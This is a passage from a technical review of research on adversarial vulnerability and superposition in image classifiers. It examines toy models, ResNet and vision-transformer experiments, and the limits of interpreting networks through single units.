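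The harm from interference depends on how often it happens. If each property appears independently in 5% of pictures, a cat and a ship appear together in only 0.25% of them, so the network can store two extra properties with little interference. If every picture contained all four properties, storing only two of them properly would work better. Superposition is therefore useful when properties are sparse, meaning absent from most inputs. In the toy models, the network packs more properties into the same units as the properties become sparser.

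### Many small overlaps

With more properties, each direction overlaps slightly with many others. Let v_j be the direction for property j, with length 1, and a_j the strength of that property. The readout of property j is

v_j · h = a_j + Σ aᵢ (v_j · vᵢ)

where the sum runs over all the other properties. The first term is the property's own activation, and the sum is interference. On ordinary inputs most of the aᵢ are zero, so the sum has few terms. The network can also learn a negative bias, which cancels small false signals at the price of slightly weakening true ones.

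For example, 100 directions in 20 dimensions must have a typical (root mean square) overlap of at least 0.2. One property at full strength then adds a false signal of about 0.2 to another property's readout, which a bias of −0.2 removes. But all 99 other properties could instead each rise or fall by only 0.05. If the signs of these changes are random, the readout typically shifts by 0.1, and the bias still removes it. If each change has the same sign as that property's overlap with the one being read out, the shift is 99 × 0.05 × 0.2 ≈ 1.0, as much as if the property being read out were fully present.

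Many small changes add up here, just as they do when FGSM works on a single unit, except that the changes are to properties instead of pixels. Together, the 99 changes have an l2 size of 0.5 and shift the readout by 1.0. If the 100 directions were perpendicular, a change of size 0.5 could shift any readout by at most 0.5.

In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, Gorton and Lewis (2025) connect this with compressed sensing, the mathematics of recovering a sparse list of numbers from a few measurements. Its guarantees hold with high probability for random inputs but don't cover inputs chosen to make the recovery fail.

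### Changing the crowding, then changing the training

Gorton and Lewis used the same kind of toy model, with 100 properties and 20 hidden units, to test cause and effect in both directions. They couldn't set the amount of superposition directly, so they varied sparsity by training 30 models on data in which each property was present in anywhere from 10% to 100% of inputs. They measured superposition by summing the squared weights and dividing by the number of dimensions. A stored direction has a length of about 1, so the result is roughly the number of stored properties per dimension.

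They then attacked each model with a one-step gradient attack whose l2 norm was 10% of the average input's, and compared its reconstruction error with that of the model without superposition. Vulnerability rose with superposition. When they used the attack that Elhage and colleagues had derived analytically for each output, the correlation between vulnerability and superposition was about 0.99.

The trend had one dip, where models stored properties in opposite pairs, as in the cat-and-ship example. Gorton and Lewis don't explain it. It possibly occurs because each direction then overlaps with only one other, so an attacker can use few other properties to interfere with it.

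Gorton and Lewis point out that changing the sparsity also changes the inputs being attacked. They expect this to hide part of the effect, because sparser inputs activate fewer ReLUs, leaving an attack fewer paths to the output.

In the second test, the researchers trained new models for 150,000 steps on an even mix of ordinary and attacked inputs. At the same sparsity, these models were less vulnerable than ordinary models and had less superposition. In one pair they compared closely, the average overlap in the ordinary model was about twice that in the robust one. An attack on the ordinary model activated many overlapping properties at once, while an attack on the robust model activated about as few as a clean input did. The robust models were often harder to attack than their amount of superposition would predict, so the arrangement of the overlaps seems to matter as well as their total.

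The sum of squared weights is an imperfect count of the stored directions, because adversarial training could lower it by shortening them all without removing any. For example, sixty directions of length 0.9 would count as about 49, since each contributes 0.9², or 0.81.

### A proxy for superposition in ResNet18

Nobody knows all the properties that a real image classifier stores, so Gorton and Lewis used the errors of a sparse autoencoder as a proxy for their number. A sparse autoencoder is a model trained to reconstruct a layer's activations as a sum of a few feature directions from a large learned dictionary. If it can use only a fixed number of directions, its errors should be larger when the layer packs more properties into the same number of units.

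Gorton and Lewis took ResNet18 networks that other researchers had adversarially trained on ImageNet with l2 limits of 0, 1, 3 and 5, and trained autoencoders on their activations that could use 8, 16 or 32 directions per input. The reconstruction error was smaller for more robust networks. Gorton and Lewis could think of no explanation other than reduced superposition. However, a robust network's activations may vary along fewer directions overall, so that any compression method would reproduce them better, whether or not the network had been storing more properties than it has units.

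They also counted how many dictionary directions were active for ordinary and attacked images, using 100,000 images per condition.

| Place in ResNet18 | Unaltered | FGSM | PGD |
|---|---|---|---|
| First convolution | 36 | 46 | 40 |
| Residual stage 1 | 33 | 42 | 42 |
| Residual stage 2 | 62 | 68 | 76 |
| Residual stage 3 | 73 | 75 | 101 |
| Residual stage 4 | 126 | 128 | 351 |

Under PGD, the count rises by 12% after the first convolution and by 179% in the last stage. Gorton and Lewis read this as a sign that interference compounds. An attack activates unwanted directions in one layer, and these feed into the next layer, where they can again combine against a target.

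The argument gives a reason to expect sensitive directions in each layer, but the experiment doesn't test it directly. An attacker controls only the pixels, so a single perturbation has to produce a useful combination in every layer, and misalignment between layers can prevent that. The number of active directions in the last stage could also rise for other reasons. The dictionary was fitted to ordinary activations and may need many directions to approximate an unfamiliar one. If PGD makes the activations larger, more directions will also pass the threshold for counting as active. In the FGSM column, the increase shrinks from 28% after the first convolution to 2% in the last stage, which doesn't fit the argument well either.

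Gorton and Lewis acknowledge that their evidence in real networks relies on proxies and that they tested the relationship in only one direction. They changed robustness and observed the effect on superposition, but had no way to change superposition. They therefore can't say how much of a real network's fragility comes from superposition.

### When adversarial training adds features

Bereska, Tzifa-Kratira and colleagues (2025), in *Superposition as Lossy Compression*, tested the prediction that adversarial training should reduce superposition, and found that it often did the opposite. They also trained sparse autoencoders, but measured how evenly a layer uses the dictionary. If pᵢ is the share of the total activation that goes to direction i, the number of effective features is

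F = exp(−Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ)

If 100 directions share the activation equally, F is 100. If one has half the activation and the other 99 share the rest equally, F is about 20. Dividing F by the number of units gives their measure of superposition. In toy models where they knew the true amount of superposition, the measure's correlation with it was 0.94.

They adversarially trained networks of several sizes on handwritten digits, pictures of clothing and CIFAR-10. On tasks with two classes, F rose to as much as twice its original value, but with ten classes it mostly fell, by up to 60%. Single-layer networks with 8 units lost features on every task, while those with 512 units gained them even with ten classes. In a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10, F fell in the early layers and rose steeply in the later ones.

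This is good evidence against the claim that adversarial training always reduces superposition, but weaker evidence against the claim that interference makes networks fragile. A layer with spare capacity can represent more properties without making their directions overlap more, and F measures how evenly a network uses its directions, not the angles between them. For ResNet-18, the two groups used different measures on different photographs, so their results don't directly contradict each other. But anyone who cites the smaller autoencoder errors of robust ImageNet networks as proof of reduced superposition has to explain why the other measure rises in the later layers of a similar network.

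### Predicting an attack from the overlaps

Stevinson and colleagues asked whether one can calculate from the overlaps which perturbation an attack will find. In their artificial task, the input contains several pieces of evidence for each class, and the correct label is the class with the largest total. Their linear network compresses the input into m units with a matrix W_e, then computes one logit for each of k classes, where k is larger than m.

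To move the answer from class s to class t, an attacker has to raise z_t − z_s. A perturbation δ changes this difference by (w_t − w_s) · W_e δ. For a fixed l2 size, the change is largest when

δ ∝ W_eᵀ (w_t − w_s)

so the attack alters the evidence for each class in proportion to the overlap between its direction and w_t − w_s.

For example, suppose the evidence in the network with two units for four classes is 0.7 for "cat", 0.6 for "dog" and 0.1 each for "ship" and "truck". Unit 1 is then 0.6 and unit 2 is 0.5, so the network answers "cat". According to the formula, the best attack towards "dog" lowers "cat" and "truck" and raises "dog" and "ship", all by the same amount. With changes of 0.03, the evidence becomes 0.67 for "cat", 0.63 for "dog", 0.13 for "ship" and 0.07 for "truck". Unit 1 falls to 0.54 and unit 2 rises to 0.56, so the network now answers "dog", although the evidence for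 "cat" is still the strongest. Half of the change in each unit came from the evidence for ships and trucks, which is irrelevant to the choice between a cat and a dog.

Stevinson and colleagues compared the formula with perturbations found by PGD. The cosine similarity (1 for identical directions, 0 for perpendicular ones) was 0.97 with 6 classes in 2 units, 0.96 with 30 in 10 and 0.92 with 90 in 30. For random directions it was 0.00. The close match is not very surprising, because W_eᵀ(w_t − w_s) is the gradient of z_t − z_s in a linear network, and PGD follows gradients. A linear network without superposition would match the formula too. Superposition adds the part of the perturbation that falls on unrelated classes.

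The control experiment, in which the network had as many units as classes, is stronger evidence. The network learned perpendicular directions, and none of 1,000 attempted attacks succeeded at any size tested. Such a network can compute the true totals, so a perturbation that changes its answer also changes the correct label. Robust accuracy fell steadily when the researchers added classes without adding units. When they forced one class's direction to stay perpendicular to all the others, attacks between the other classes did not change the evidence for that class.

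The control also shows that this task is unusual, because a linear network with enough units can represent the correct rule exactly, so it has no errors for an attacker to find. Nobody knows such a rule for photographs, and adding units to a photograph classifier would not provide one.

### Why attacks transfer between some models

If one model's directions are a rotated copy of another's, the overlaps are the same in both models, so the formula gives both the same best attack. Whether two models learn such similar arrangements depends on the data. Stevinson and colleagues trained models with 7 classes in 2 units on three kinds of data and compared 45 pairs of models for each kind. The models in each pair differed only in their random starting weights.

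When the inputs were independent, the models arranged their directions differently each time, and only 5% of attacks on one model worked on the other. When the evidence for certain pairs of classes tended to appear together, the models gave the two classes in each pair perpendicular directions, and 33% of attacks transferred. When the classes formed a ring in which neighbours often appeared together, the models arrived at nearly identical arrangements, and 98% of attacks transferred.

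This could explain why ordinary adversarial examples often fool other networks, while Nakkiran was able to design some that fool only one. A perturbation can exploit feature overlaps that the data produce in every network, or overlaps that arose by chance in a single network.

### Vision transformers with a narrow last layer

To test the account on photographs, Stevinson and colleagues inserted a bottleneck before the last layer of a 12-layer vision transformer. They calculated two profiles for each successful attack. The first is the overlap of every class direction with w_t − w_s, which depends only on the last layer's weights. The second is how much the perturbation pushes the picture towards each class, calculated from the gradients of the logits with respect to the pixels. They excluded the source and target classes from the comparison because the two profiles agree on those by construction.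 The table shows the averages for CIFAR-10 under attacks limited to 2/255.

| Units in the bottleneck | 2 | 3 | 5 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correlation of the two profiles | 0.89 | 0.81 | 0.59 | 0.16 |
| Average overlap between class directions | 0.61 | 0.43 | 0.23 | 0.12 |
| Accuracy on unaltered pictures | 58.7% | 79.0% | 87.4% | 89.3% |

On CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes, the correlation fell from 0.61 with 20 units to 0.34 with 100. The effect did not require a physical bottleneck. Weight decay, a common training method that penalises large weights, also makes a network use fewer dimensions. As the researchers increased weight decay in a transformer without a bottleneck, the number of dimensions that held 95% of the variation fell from 29 to 6, and the correlation rose from 0.14 to 0.79.

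These correlations describe the structure of successful attacks and don't measure how easily an attack succeeds. The high values are partly due to arithmetic. With two units in the bottleneck, two numbers determine the change in all ten logits, and a successful attack has to move those numbers broadly towards the target class, so the two profiles can differ only a little. Attacks also succeeded on the transformers with ten units, where the correlation was low. Overlaps between class directions contributed little to those attacks, so the weakness of these transformers must lie mostly elsewhere, perhaps in earlier layers.

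Stevinson and colleagues claim that superposition is sufficient for adversarial vulnerability, but not that it is necessary. An attack exploits whichever weakness requires the smallest perturbation. They expect superposition to matter most in networks that are short of capacity.

### Which properties does adversarial training drop?

Gorton and Lewis found that adversarial training reduced superposition in toy models, but they offered only an informal idea of why. In *Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?*, Elimadi (2026) proposed that robust models give up non-robust features and so have less to store. Elimadi used the same toy model and counted a feature as dropped if its direction was shorter than 0.01. Unlike the squared-weight measure, this threshold separates directions that have disappeared from those that have only become shorter. Adversarially trained models dropped more features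 than ordinary ones at all four levels of sparsity tested, but Elimadi had chosen these levels from the range in which that difference appears.

Elimadi then built data in which 30 of the 100 properties were "robust", with values multiplied by 6.0, and the other 70 were "non-robust", with values multiplied by 0.2. The adversarially trained model dropped exactly those 70 at every level of sparsity, while the ordinary model dropped none at the two highest levels.

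The design made this outcome very likely. The attack's l2 size was 10% of the average input's, or roughly 1 to 1.4, while no non-robust value could exceed 0.2, so the attacker could overwhelm any of the 70 non-robust features several times over. Dropping these features also added little to the loss, which squares the errors, so a value 30 times smaller counts 900 times less. The toy task has no labels, so "non-robust" here means weak, not "predictive but reversible" as in the work of Ilyas and colleagues. Elimadi calls it an approximation.

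Another claim is that the dropped properties interfered more than the ones the model kept. But the paper's interference matrix, WWᵀ, is 20 × 20 and compares hidden units. Comparing properties would require WᵀW, which is 100 × 100. The code may have used the right matrix, but the comparison would still be a problem because the vector for a dropped property is almost zero, so scaling it to a standard length mostly amplifies leftover noise.

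The proposal is still useful because it suggests another explanation for the earlier result. If a model becomes robust by dropping weak properties, reduced superposition may be a side effect. The finding that adversarial training reduces superposition would then not be evidence that superposition caused the fragility. Evidence for that claim would have to come from the other direction of the experiment, in which Gorton and Lewis changed the sparsity, and from the control by Stevinson and colleagues.

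### Fragility without crowding

A network can be fragile in a similar way even when it has far more units than it needs. Gao, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *Feature compression is the root cause of adversarial fragility*, compared accurate networks with a classifier that picks the class of the nearest data point. They use "compression" to mean that a network responds to only a small part of the difference between two classes, whether or not it is short of units.

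Their main theorem concerns inputs x = Az, where z is a list of d values that are each +1 or −1, and A is a random matrix. The label is the last value of z. Four points show the idea in two dimensions. Let the first value of z add or subtract (10, 0), and let the second, which is the label, add or subtract (5, 1):

label +1: (15, 1) and (−5, 1)

label −1: (5, −1) and (−15, −1)

The nearest points with different labels are 10.2 apart, so no change smaller than 5.1 flips the nearest-point classifier's answer. A linear network whose output equals the label cannot depend on the first value of z, so its output depends only on the vertical coordinate. A change slightly larger than 1 is then enough to flip its answer.

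With d dimensions, the network has to ignore d − 1 directions. The last column of A has length about √d, but removing its components along those directions typically leaves a vector of length only about 1. Gao and colleagues proved that, with high probability, the two classes lie at least a constant times √d apart, while a perturbation of constant size is enough to flip the network's answer.

They trained linear networks with 12 inputs and 3,000 hidden units on such data, after lengthening the columns of A that don't affect the label. In 18 of the 20 runs with perfect training accuracy, the network learned almost exactly the predicted direction. On average, the theory predicted that the network would withstand 33% of the change that the nearest-point classifier can, and the measured direction implied 36%. Superposition was unnecessary in the hidden layer, which had 250 times as many units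 as there were inputs.

Researchers have argued that, for nonlinear networks, an attack needs to be only about cos θ times as long as the straight path to the other class, where θ is the angle between that path and the network's gradient. This assumes that the gradient keeps roughly the same length along the way. They tested the prediction on an ImageNet classifier, using four photographs of spaniels and the nearest photographs of Afghan hounds. The predicted attack lengths were 3% to 8% of half the distance between the photographs, and the lengths of the attacks they found were 6% to 8%.

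The comparison with an "optimal" classifier is the weak point. The nearest-point rule is optimal for the artificial data, but the nearest photograph in pixel distance is a poor guide to what a picture shows. The small angle for ImageNet may therefore mean only that two photographs of different dogs differ in many ways unrelated to breed, which a good classifier should ignore. The theorem applies to linear networks that fit the data exactly. Gao, Lu and colleagues (2026) restated it under a more cautious title, *Feature Compression May Be the Root Cause of Adversarial Fragility*.

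When the directions for different properties overlap, a network can use superposition, reading each property along its own direction and accepting interference from the others. With this kind of compression, it instead reads only the part of each direction that is perpendicular to all the others, which removes the interference but leaves a weak signal that a small perturbation can reverse.

### Is the fragility in the data or in the network?

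Gao and colleagues reject the view that non-robust features in the data cause fragility. They argue that such a feature may be a fragment of a robust one, and that removing it from the data could take away something a robust classifier needs. The four points illustrate the first claim. The vertical coordinate predicts the label perfectly, but a change of just over 1 can reverse the prediction, so for attacks of that size it is a useful non-robust feature as Ilyas and colleagues define the term. It is also one component of a difference that the nearest-point classifier uses robustly. That classifier hardly needs it in this example, though, since removing it would reduce the change the classifier can withstand only from 5.1 to 5.0. The example also depends as much on the data as on the network, because the linear network would be as robust as the nearest-point classifier if the two directions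 were perpendicular.

Stevinson and colleagues present superposition as an explanation that complements non-robust features. In their account, the same property can be robust in one network and fragile in another, depending on whether its direction overlaps with those that decide the label. The data still matter, because correlations between properties affect how the directions overlap. Their account contradicts only the strongest version of the data view, in which a network without faults of its own would be just as fragile. In the artificial task, networks trained on the same kind of data were fragile only when units were scarce.

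The fixed-target experiment of Ilyas and colleagues is the hardest result to explain by interference alone. The new networks in that experiment learned from the perturbations to recognise unaltered photographs. They could not have done so if a perturbation towards "cat" merely activated unrelated properties whose directions happen to overlap with the one for "cat". Gorton and Lewis suggest that the perturbations consist of interfering combinations of useful patterns, but they didn't test this. For the explanation to work, the overlaps must reflect something real about the classes. The vision transformers provide some support for this, since different training runs produced similar overlaps and the directions for "cat" and "dog" lay closer together than those for less similar classes. An attack through such an overlap would add a pattern that is present in the data, a little of what cats actually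 share with other animals.

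## What can be learned from a single unit?

Researchers often begin to explain a network by naming its units, such as the "bed" unit or the "airplane" unit. Superposition makes these names risky, because one unit may represent several properties. Most experiments on these names use image classifiers, where a "unit" of a convolutional layer usually means a whole channel.

### How a unit gets its name

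The simplest way to study a unit is to run many pictures through the network and look at the ten or so that activate the unit most. If they all contain beds, researchers label it a bed unit. But these pictures don't show what activates the unit more weakly. Suppose a unit outputs 10 for a cat, 6 for a car and 0 for everything else, and the collection has four times as many pictures of cars as of cats. The unit's top pictures will all show cats, even though four out of five pictures that activate it show cars.

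A second method compares the unit with labels. Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017), in *Network Dissection*, assembled pictures with labels for nearly 1,200 concepts, from colours to objects, most of them marked pixel by pixel. For each unit they found the activation level that it exceeds at only 0.5% of positions, highlighted those positions, and scored the overlap with every concept:

IoU = (area both highlighted and labelled) / (area highlighted, labelled or both)

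A unit counts as a detector if its highest intersection over union (IoU) score for any concept is above 0.04, and it takes the name of that concept.

This is a low bar. If the highlighted and labelled areas are equally large, a unit can pass with only 8% of its highlighted area on the concept. How hard the bar is to meet also depends on the size of the concept. If a unit highlights 0.5% of the total picture area, it can't meet the bar for a concept that covers more than 12.5% of that area, even if every highlighted position lies on the concept.

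The names still made reasonable sense to people. In the last convolutional layer of AlexNet, raters accepted 71% of the automatic names and 91% of the names written by people. In the first layer, they accepted 37% of the automatic names and 82% of those written by people. These percentages cover only the units that people had named consistently, which were 194 of 256 in the last convolutional layer and 57 of 96 in the first.

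*Artificial Neural Nets and the Representation of Human Concepts* (2023) objects that the overlap does not show whether the network uses the unit as its name suggests. It adds that only a small fraction of units pass the threshold even in ResNet, which did best on this test, and that only about a quarter of the concepts match any unit.

Researchers test whether a network uses a unit by ablating it, which usually means setting its output to zero for every input, and measuring how much accuracy drops. Ablation can miss a unit the network uses if another unit carries the same information, because the network may need only one of them. *Ablation Studies in Artificial Neural Networks* (2019) reports that removing two units together sometimes did more harm than the sum of removing each alone. The result also depends on the value that replaces the unit's output. Morcos, Barrett and colleagues found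 in *On the importance of single directions for generalization* (2018) that fixing units at their average activation did more damage than fixing them at zero.

### Random directions and rotated units

In the 2013 paper that introduced adversarial examples, Szegedy and colleagues also questioned the use of top pictures. They compared the pictures that most activate a single unit with those that have the largest v·h(x), where v is a random direction in the same layer. In a network for handwritten digits, the top pictures for one unit shared a round stroke at the bottom, and those for one random direction shared a loop at the lower left. In AlexNet, too, the top pictures for random directions looked as meaningful as those for single units. They concluded that the information lies in the layer as a whole, and that its units are no better than random directions for inspecting it.

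Bau and colleagues tested this conclusion with their automatic score. They took the 256 units in the last convolutional layer of an AlexNet that classifies scenes, such as kitchens and coasts, and replaced the activations h with Qh, where Q is a random rotation. Each new coordinate is then a random direction. The rotation loses no information, since a network that first undoes it gives exactly the same answers. But the number of distinct concepts with a detector fell by 80%. Smaller rotations reduced the number less. *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection* (2017) reports that the full rotation also sharply reduced the number in two more AlexNets, one trained on a different set of scenes and one on ImageNet.

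The two tests measured different things. Szegedy and colleagues judged by eye whether the few pictures that scored highest along a direction had something in common. Ten pictures out of the 50,000 in ImageNet's validation set are the top 0.02%, and pictures that extreme could share a theme for almost any direction. For example, a direction that happens to weight fur, grass and yellow would have golden dogs on lawns at the top. Network Dissection tests whether the top 0.5% of positions match one entry on a fixed list of concepts, which does not include "golden dog on a lawn". So random directions can have recognisable top pictures even though units match single, familiar concepts far more often than random directions do.

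The 80% is a loss of distinct concepts, so we can't infer from it how many of the rotated coordinates still matched a concept. Because people wrote the list of concepts, the score measures agreement with human vocabulary. Bau and colleagues acknowledge that a unit will score badly if it tracks an understandable concept missing from the list.

### Why units can differ from other directions

Training might align concepts with units because the ReLU acts on each unit separately. Suppose two units have totals of 1 and −1. The ReLU turns these into 1 and 0. If we first rotate the totals by 45 degrees, they become 1.41 and 0, which the ReLU leaves unchanged, so rotating back gives the original 1 and −1.

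*On the Symmetries of Deep Learning Models and their Internal Representations* (2022) proves that an invertible linear change before a ReLU can be replaced by a linear change after it only if the original change consists of reordering the units and multiplying each by a positive number. Without a nonlinearity, the next layer's weights could compensate for any invertible linear change, and the units would have no special status.

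The paper then repeats the rotation test on three ImageNet networks. Rotation reduced the number of matched concepts in an ordinary ResNet-50, which applies a ReLU after each residual connection. It did not reduce the number in a ResNet-50 retrained without that ReLU, and it increased the number in ConvNeXt, a newer design that also lacks it. Before rotation, both networks without the ReLU had far fewer units that matched concepts than the ordinary ResNet-50. The 2017 result therefore doesn't extend to every layer of every network. By the same reasoning, there is less reason to expect the individual coordinates of a transformer's residual stream to be meaningful, since no such nonlinearity acts directly on the running sum.

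Another experiment in the paper joined the first half of one small CIFAR-10 network to the second half of another, trained from different random weights. When the connecting layer could only reorder and rescale units, the joined network's accuracy was within 10 percentage points of the originals' at all but one layer. With an unrestricted linear connection, its accuracy nearly matched theirs. So the two networks had learned many of the same units, but some of what they shared was spread over combinations of units.

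### Are the nameable units the important ones?

Morcos and colleagues measured how strongly each unit prefers one class:

selectivity = (μ_max − μ_rest) / (μ_max + μ_rest)

Here μ_max is the unit's average activation for the class that activates it most, and μ_rest is its average for all the others. A unit that averages 3 for cats and 1 for everything else has a selectivity of 0.5. They removed units one at a time and compared the damage with each unit's selectivity. The rank correlation between the two was 0.095 in a network for handwritten digits and −0.428 in one for CIFAR-10, mostly because of its early layers. In a ResNet trained on ImageNet, removing selective units did no more harm than removing others. They warned that explaining networks through highly selective units might be misleading. But they measured selectivity for whole classes, and left open whether the result holds for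 properties such as wheels or fur.

Averaging accuracy over all the classes hides much of the damage from removing a single unit. Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2018) found this in *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation*, using an AlexNet that sorts photographs into 365 kinds of scene. When they removed a unit that responds to beds, overall accuracy fell only from 50.6% to 50.4%, but accuracy fell by 23 percentage points on youth hostels and by 15 on bedrooms. An average drop of 0.2 points over 365 classes adds up to about 73 points, so those two classes account for more than half of it. Removing a waterfall unit lowered accuracy on waterfalls by 50 points.

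For more than half of the units in the last convolutional layer, removing that unit lowered accuracy on at least one class by more than 10 points. Picking out the worst of 365 classes exaggerates the effect, since a few will do badly by chance. Zhou and colleagues therefore also removed random directions from the same layer, and accuracy on the worst-hit classes fell by less. They confirmed that a unit's class selectivity is a poor guide to its effect on overall accuracy, but found that removing more selective units did more damage to the worst-hit class.

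Ablation tests a network that has already learned to rely on its units. Leavitt and Morcos (2020), in *Selectivity considered harmful*, asked whether networks need selective units at all by adding a penalty on average selectivity to the training loss. In a ResNet18 trained on Tiny ImageNet, this raised accuracy by more than 2%. In a ResNet20 trained on CIFAR-10, they could reduce selectivity by a factor of 2.5 without losing accuracy, and by a factor of about 20 with a loss of about 2%. When they rewarded selectivity instead, every network performed worse. They also checked whether the penalty had merely moved selectivity from single units into combinations of units, and found that it had fallen there too.

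*Towards falsifiable interpretability research* (2020) concludes that looking at the class selectivity of single units may be a "red herring". That is too strong for a network that has a bed unit, such as Zhou and colleagues' AlexNet, which used the unit to recognise bedrooms. Another network could manage without one, and the penalty experiment shows that a network can be accurate even when its units have very little selectivity to name them by.

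The evidence from language models is mixed. Leavitt and Morcos describe a well-known "sentiment neuron", a unit that tracks sentiment in a network trained to predict text. A later study found that removing this unit had no clear effect. Another found that removing units selective for linguistic properties did more harm than removing less selective ones.

### Units with several meanings

Some units, called polysemantic, respond to several unrelated properties. In an early example, Szegedy and colleagues describe one of their digit units as sensitive to a round stroke at the top or a straight stroke at the bottom. Network Dissection can detect such cases, since one unit may pass the threshold for several concepts. But Bau and colleagues kept only the best match for each unit, so we cannot tell from their counts how many units match more than one concept.

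Superposition makes polysemantic units unavoidable. If 20 units store 100 properties and each property affects at least one unit, the average unit carries at least five. The same activation can then stand for very different pictures. In the earlier example, where unit 1 = cat − ship, a value of 0.1 could mean a faint cat and no ship, or a clear cat (0.7) with an almost equally clear ship (0.6). The other unit can't distinguish these cases because it carries only dogs and trucks.

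Even a unit with a good name is often active for other reasons. Bau, Zhu and colleagues (2020), in *Understanding the Role of Individual Units in a Deep Neural Network*, examined VGG-16, another convolutional classifier, after training on scenes. One of the 512 units in its last convolutional layer responded to airplanes, although no training label was "airplane". The researchers tested it on ImageNet, which the network had never seen. A simple threshold on this unit separated the two airplane classes from the rest with a balanced accuracy of 85.6%. (Balanced accuracy is the average of two rates, the share of airplanes that the threshold catches and the share of other pictures that it correctly leaves out.)

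That is impressive for one unit, but only two of ImageNet's thousand classes are airplanes. If the unit correctly classifies 85.6% of airplanes and 85.6% of non-airplanes, the pictures above the threshold include 1.7 classes' worth of airplanes and 144 classes' worth of other pictures, so only about one in 85 shows an airplane. A higher threshold would exclude more of the other pictures, but also more airplanes. We can't tell from the balanced accuracy whether the false alarms come from a second meaning or from things that look a little like airplanes.

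### A decision that no single unit explains

A decision may also depend on many units that each carry too little evidence to deserve a name. The 10,000 weak features in the artificial task of Tsipras and colleagues, each averaging 0.03 times the label y with a standard deviation of 1, make it possible to calculate how badly unit-level methods do in that case. Suppose that each feature has its own unit and that the network adds them up. The sum of n features has mean 0.03ny and standard deviation √n, so its sign is right with probability

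Φ(0.03 · √n)

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution.

| Features used | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| 1 | 51.2% |
| 20 | 55.3% |
| 1,000 | 82.9% |
| 3,006 | 95.0% |
| 5,000 | 98.3% |
| 10,000 | 99.87% |

An explanation that names 20 units covers evidence that is right only 55% of the time. A reader would need about 3,000 units to account for 95% accuracy, and all the methods of naming a unit fail on each of them:

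- Of the ten inputs that activate a unit most, out of 10,000, only about 55% have the label +1. They look like a random mixture.
- With 1,000 labelled inputs, a useless unit typically shows a chance correlation of about 0.03 with the label, as large as the real correlation of a weak feature.
- Removing one unit lowers accuracy by less than one decision in a million, and removing half of them lowers it only to 98.3%.

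Listing the units that contributed most to one decision is no better. For an input with label +1, the 10,000 contributions typically add up to 300. The twenty largest in favour of +1 add up to about 64, and the twenty largest against it add up to about 63. For an input with label −1, the two figures swap, so the list looks almost the same whichever answer the network gives.

The attack that reverses such decisions moves each unit by only 6% of its normal spread, so someone watching the units one at a time would see nothing unusual.

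The calculation assumes that the evidence stays spread out. If a later unit adds up all 10,000 features, its sign alone predicts the label correctly 99.87% of the time, and without it the network can no longer make the decision. The inputs that activate this unit most would nearly all have the label +1, so it would be easy to name. But the name would only repeat the label, and explaining what activates the unit would still require the 10,000 features.

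### Can an explanation be both faithful and readable?

Ilyas and colleagues drew a general conclusion about explanations from their work on non-robust features. Their argument can be set out in three premises:

1. A faithful explanation names what the network actually uses.
2. Networks trained in the ordinary way use non-robust features.
3. Non-robust features mean nothing to people.

"Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features" argues that as long as a network relies on features people can't interpret, no explanation of its decisions can be both faithful and meaningful to people. It adds that methods which build in assumptions to make explanations look cleaner hide patterns the network uses. On this view, readable explanations require changing how networks learn.

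The first premise is close to a definition, but an explanation can be more or less faithful. One that includes only the robust part of the evidence may still predict what happens if someone covers the dog's ears. The conclusion therefore applies only to complete explanations, and partial ones can still be useful.

Good evidence supports the second premise for photographs, above all the fixed-target experiment with its mislabelled pictures. But that experiment doesn't measure how much any one decision on an unaltered photograph depends on non-robust features.

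The third premise is the weakest. Ilyas and colleagues describe non-robust features as "brittle and (thus) incomprehensible to humans", but their definition refers only to the label and the allowed perturbations, so it doesn't imply that brittle features are incomprehensible. The average brightness of a picture, for instance, can be a non-robust feature, and anyone can understand it. People can understand a description of a pattern they don't see, as they do with infrared light. The mislabelled pictures are evidence that people don't notice the patterns, which is a weaker claim than the premise needs.

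Critics can also reply that an explanation can be faithful and readable without naming single units or using familiar concepts. For the weak-feature task, it is enough to say that the network adds up 10,000 numbers, each shifted towards the label by 0.03 on average. This explanation correctly predicts that removing one unit changes almost nothing, removing half lowers accuracy to 98.3%, and shifting every number by 0.06 against the label reverses the answer.

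The reply succeeds there because the 10,000 features are interchangeable. If each had its own weight and the weights followed no common pattern, a faithful explanation would be a table of 10,000 weights, which nobody could understand. So the dispute is about whether the non-robust features of real networks have short descriptions. Ilyas and colleagues don't show that these features lack short descriptions, though their argument does work against explanations limited to visible parts such as ears and wheels. A critic who proposes a new concept would have to show that it predicts the network's behaviour on new pictures.

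### When a single-unit reading holds up

The scene classifier that Bau and colleagues studied in 2020 behaves very differently from the weak-feature task. They ranked the 512 units in its last convolutional layer by how much removing each one hurt recognition of ski resorts. The top four responded to snow, mountains, houses and trees. They then removed groups of units and measured accuracy on new pictures. The second column below gives the balanced accuracy for telling ski resorts from all other scenes, where guessing gives 50%.

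| Units removed | Ski resort or not | All 365 classes |
|---|---|---|
| None | 81.4% | 53.3% |
| The 4 most important | 64.0% | not reported |
| The 20 most important | 53.5% | 52.6% |
| The other 492 | 77.7% | 2.1% |

Twenty of the 512 units were enough to preserve most of the network's ability to recognise ski resorts, whereas 20 of the 10,000 weak features would be barely better than guessing. The other classes gave similar results. Removing a class's own 20 most important units reduced its balanced accuracy to 53.0% on average, while removing the other 492 instead reduced it by only 3.6%. The units that were important to many classes also tended to match named concepts best. Even here, explaining how the network recognises ski resorts requires a group of units, because no single unit accounts for it.

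Image generators allow a more direct test because a unit's effect is visible in the picture. In a network that draws churches, Bau and colleagues removed the 20 units that best matched trees, and the area covered by trees shrank by 53.3% while the buildings stayed the same. Switching on 20 door units added doors to buildings but almost never to trees or the sky, so a unit's effect depends on the activity around it.

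A single unit's name is therefore most trustworthy when a nonlinearity acts on each unit in the layer, the name predicts the unit's weaker responses as well as its strongest ones, and removing the unit harms the decisions that the name suggests. The bed unit passes the last test. The airplane unit separates new pictures well, apart from its many false alarms, but Bau and colleagues report no test of removing it alone.

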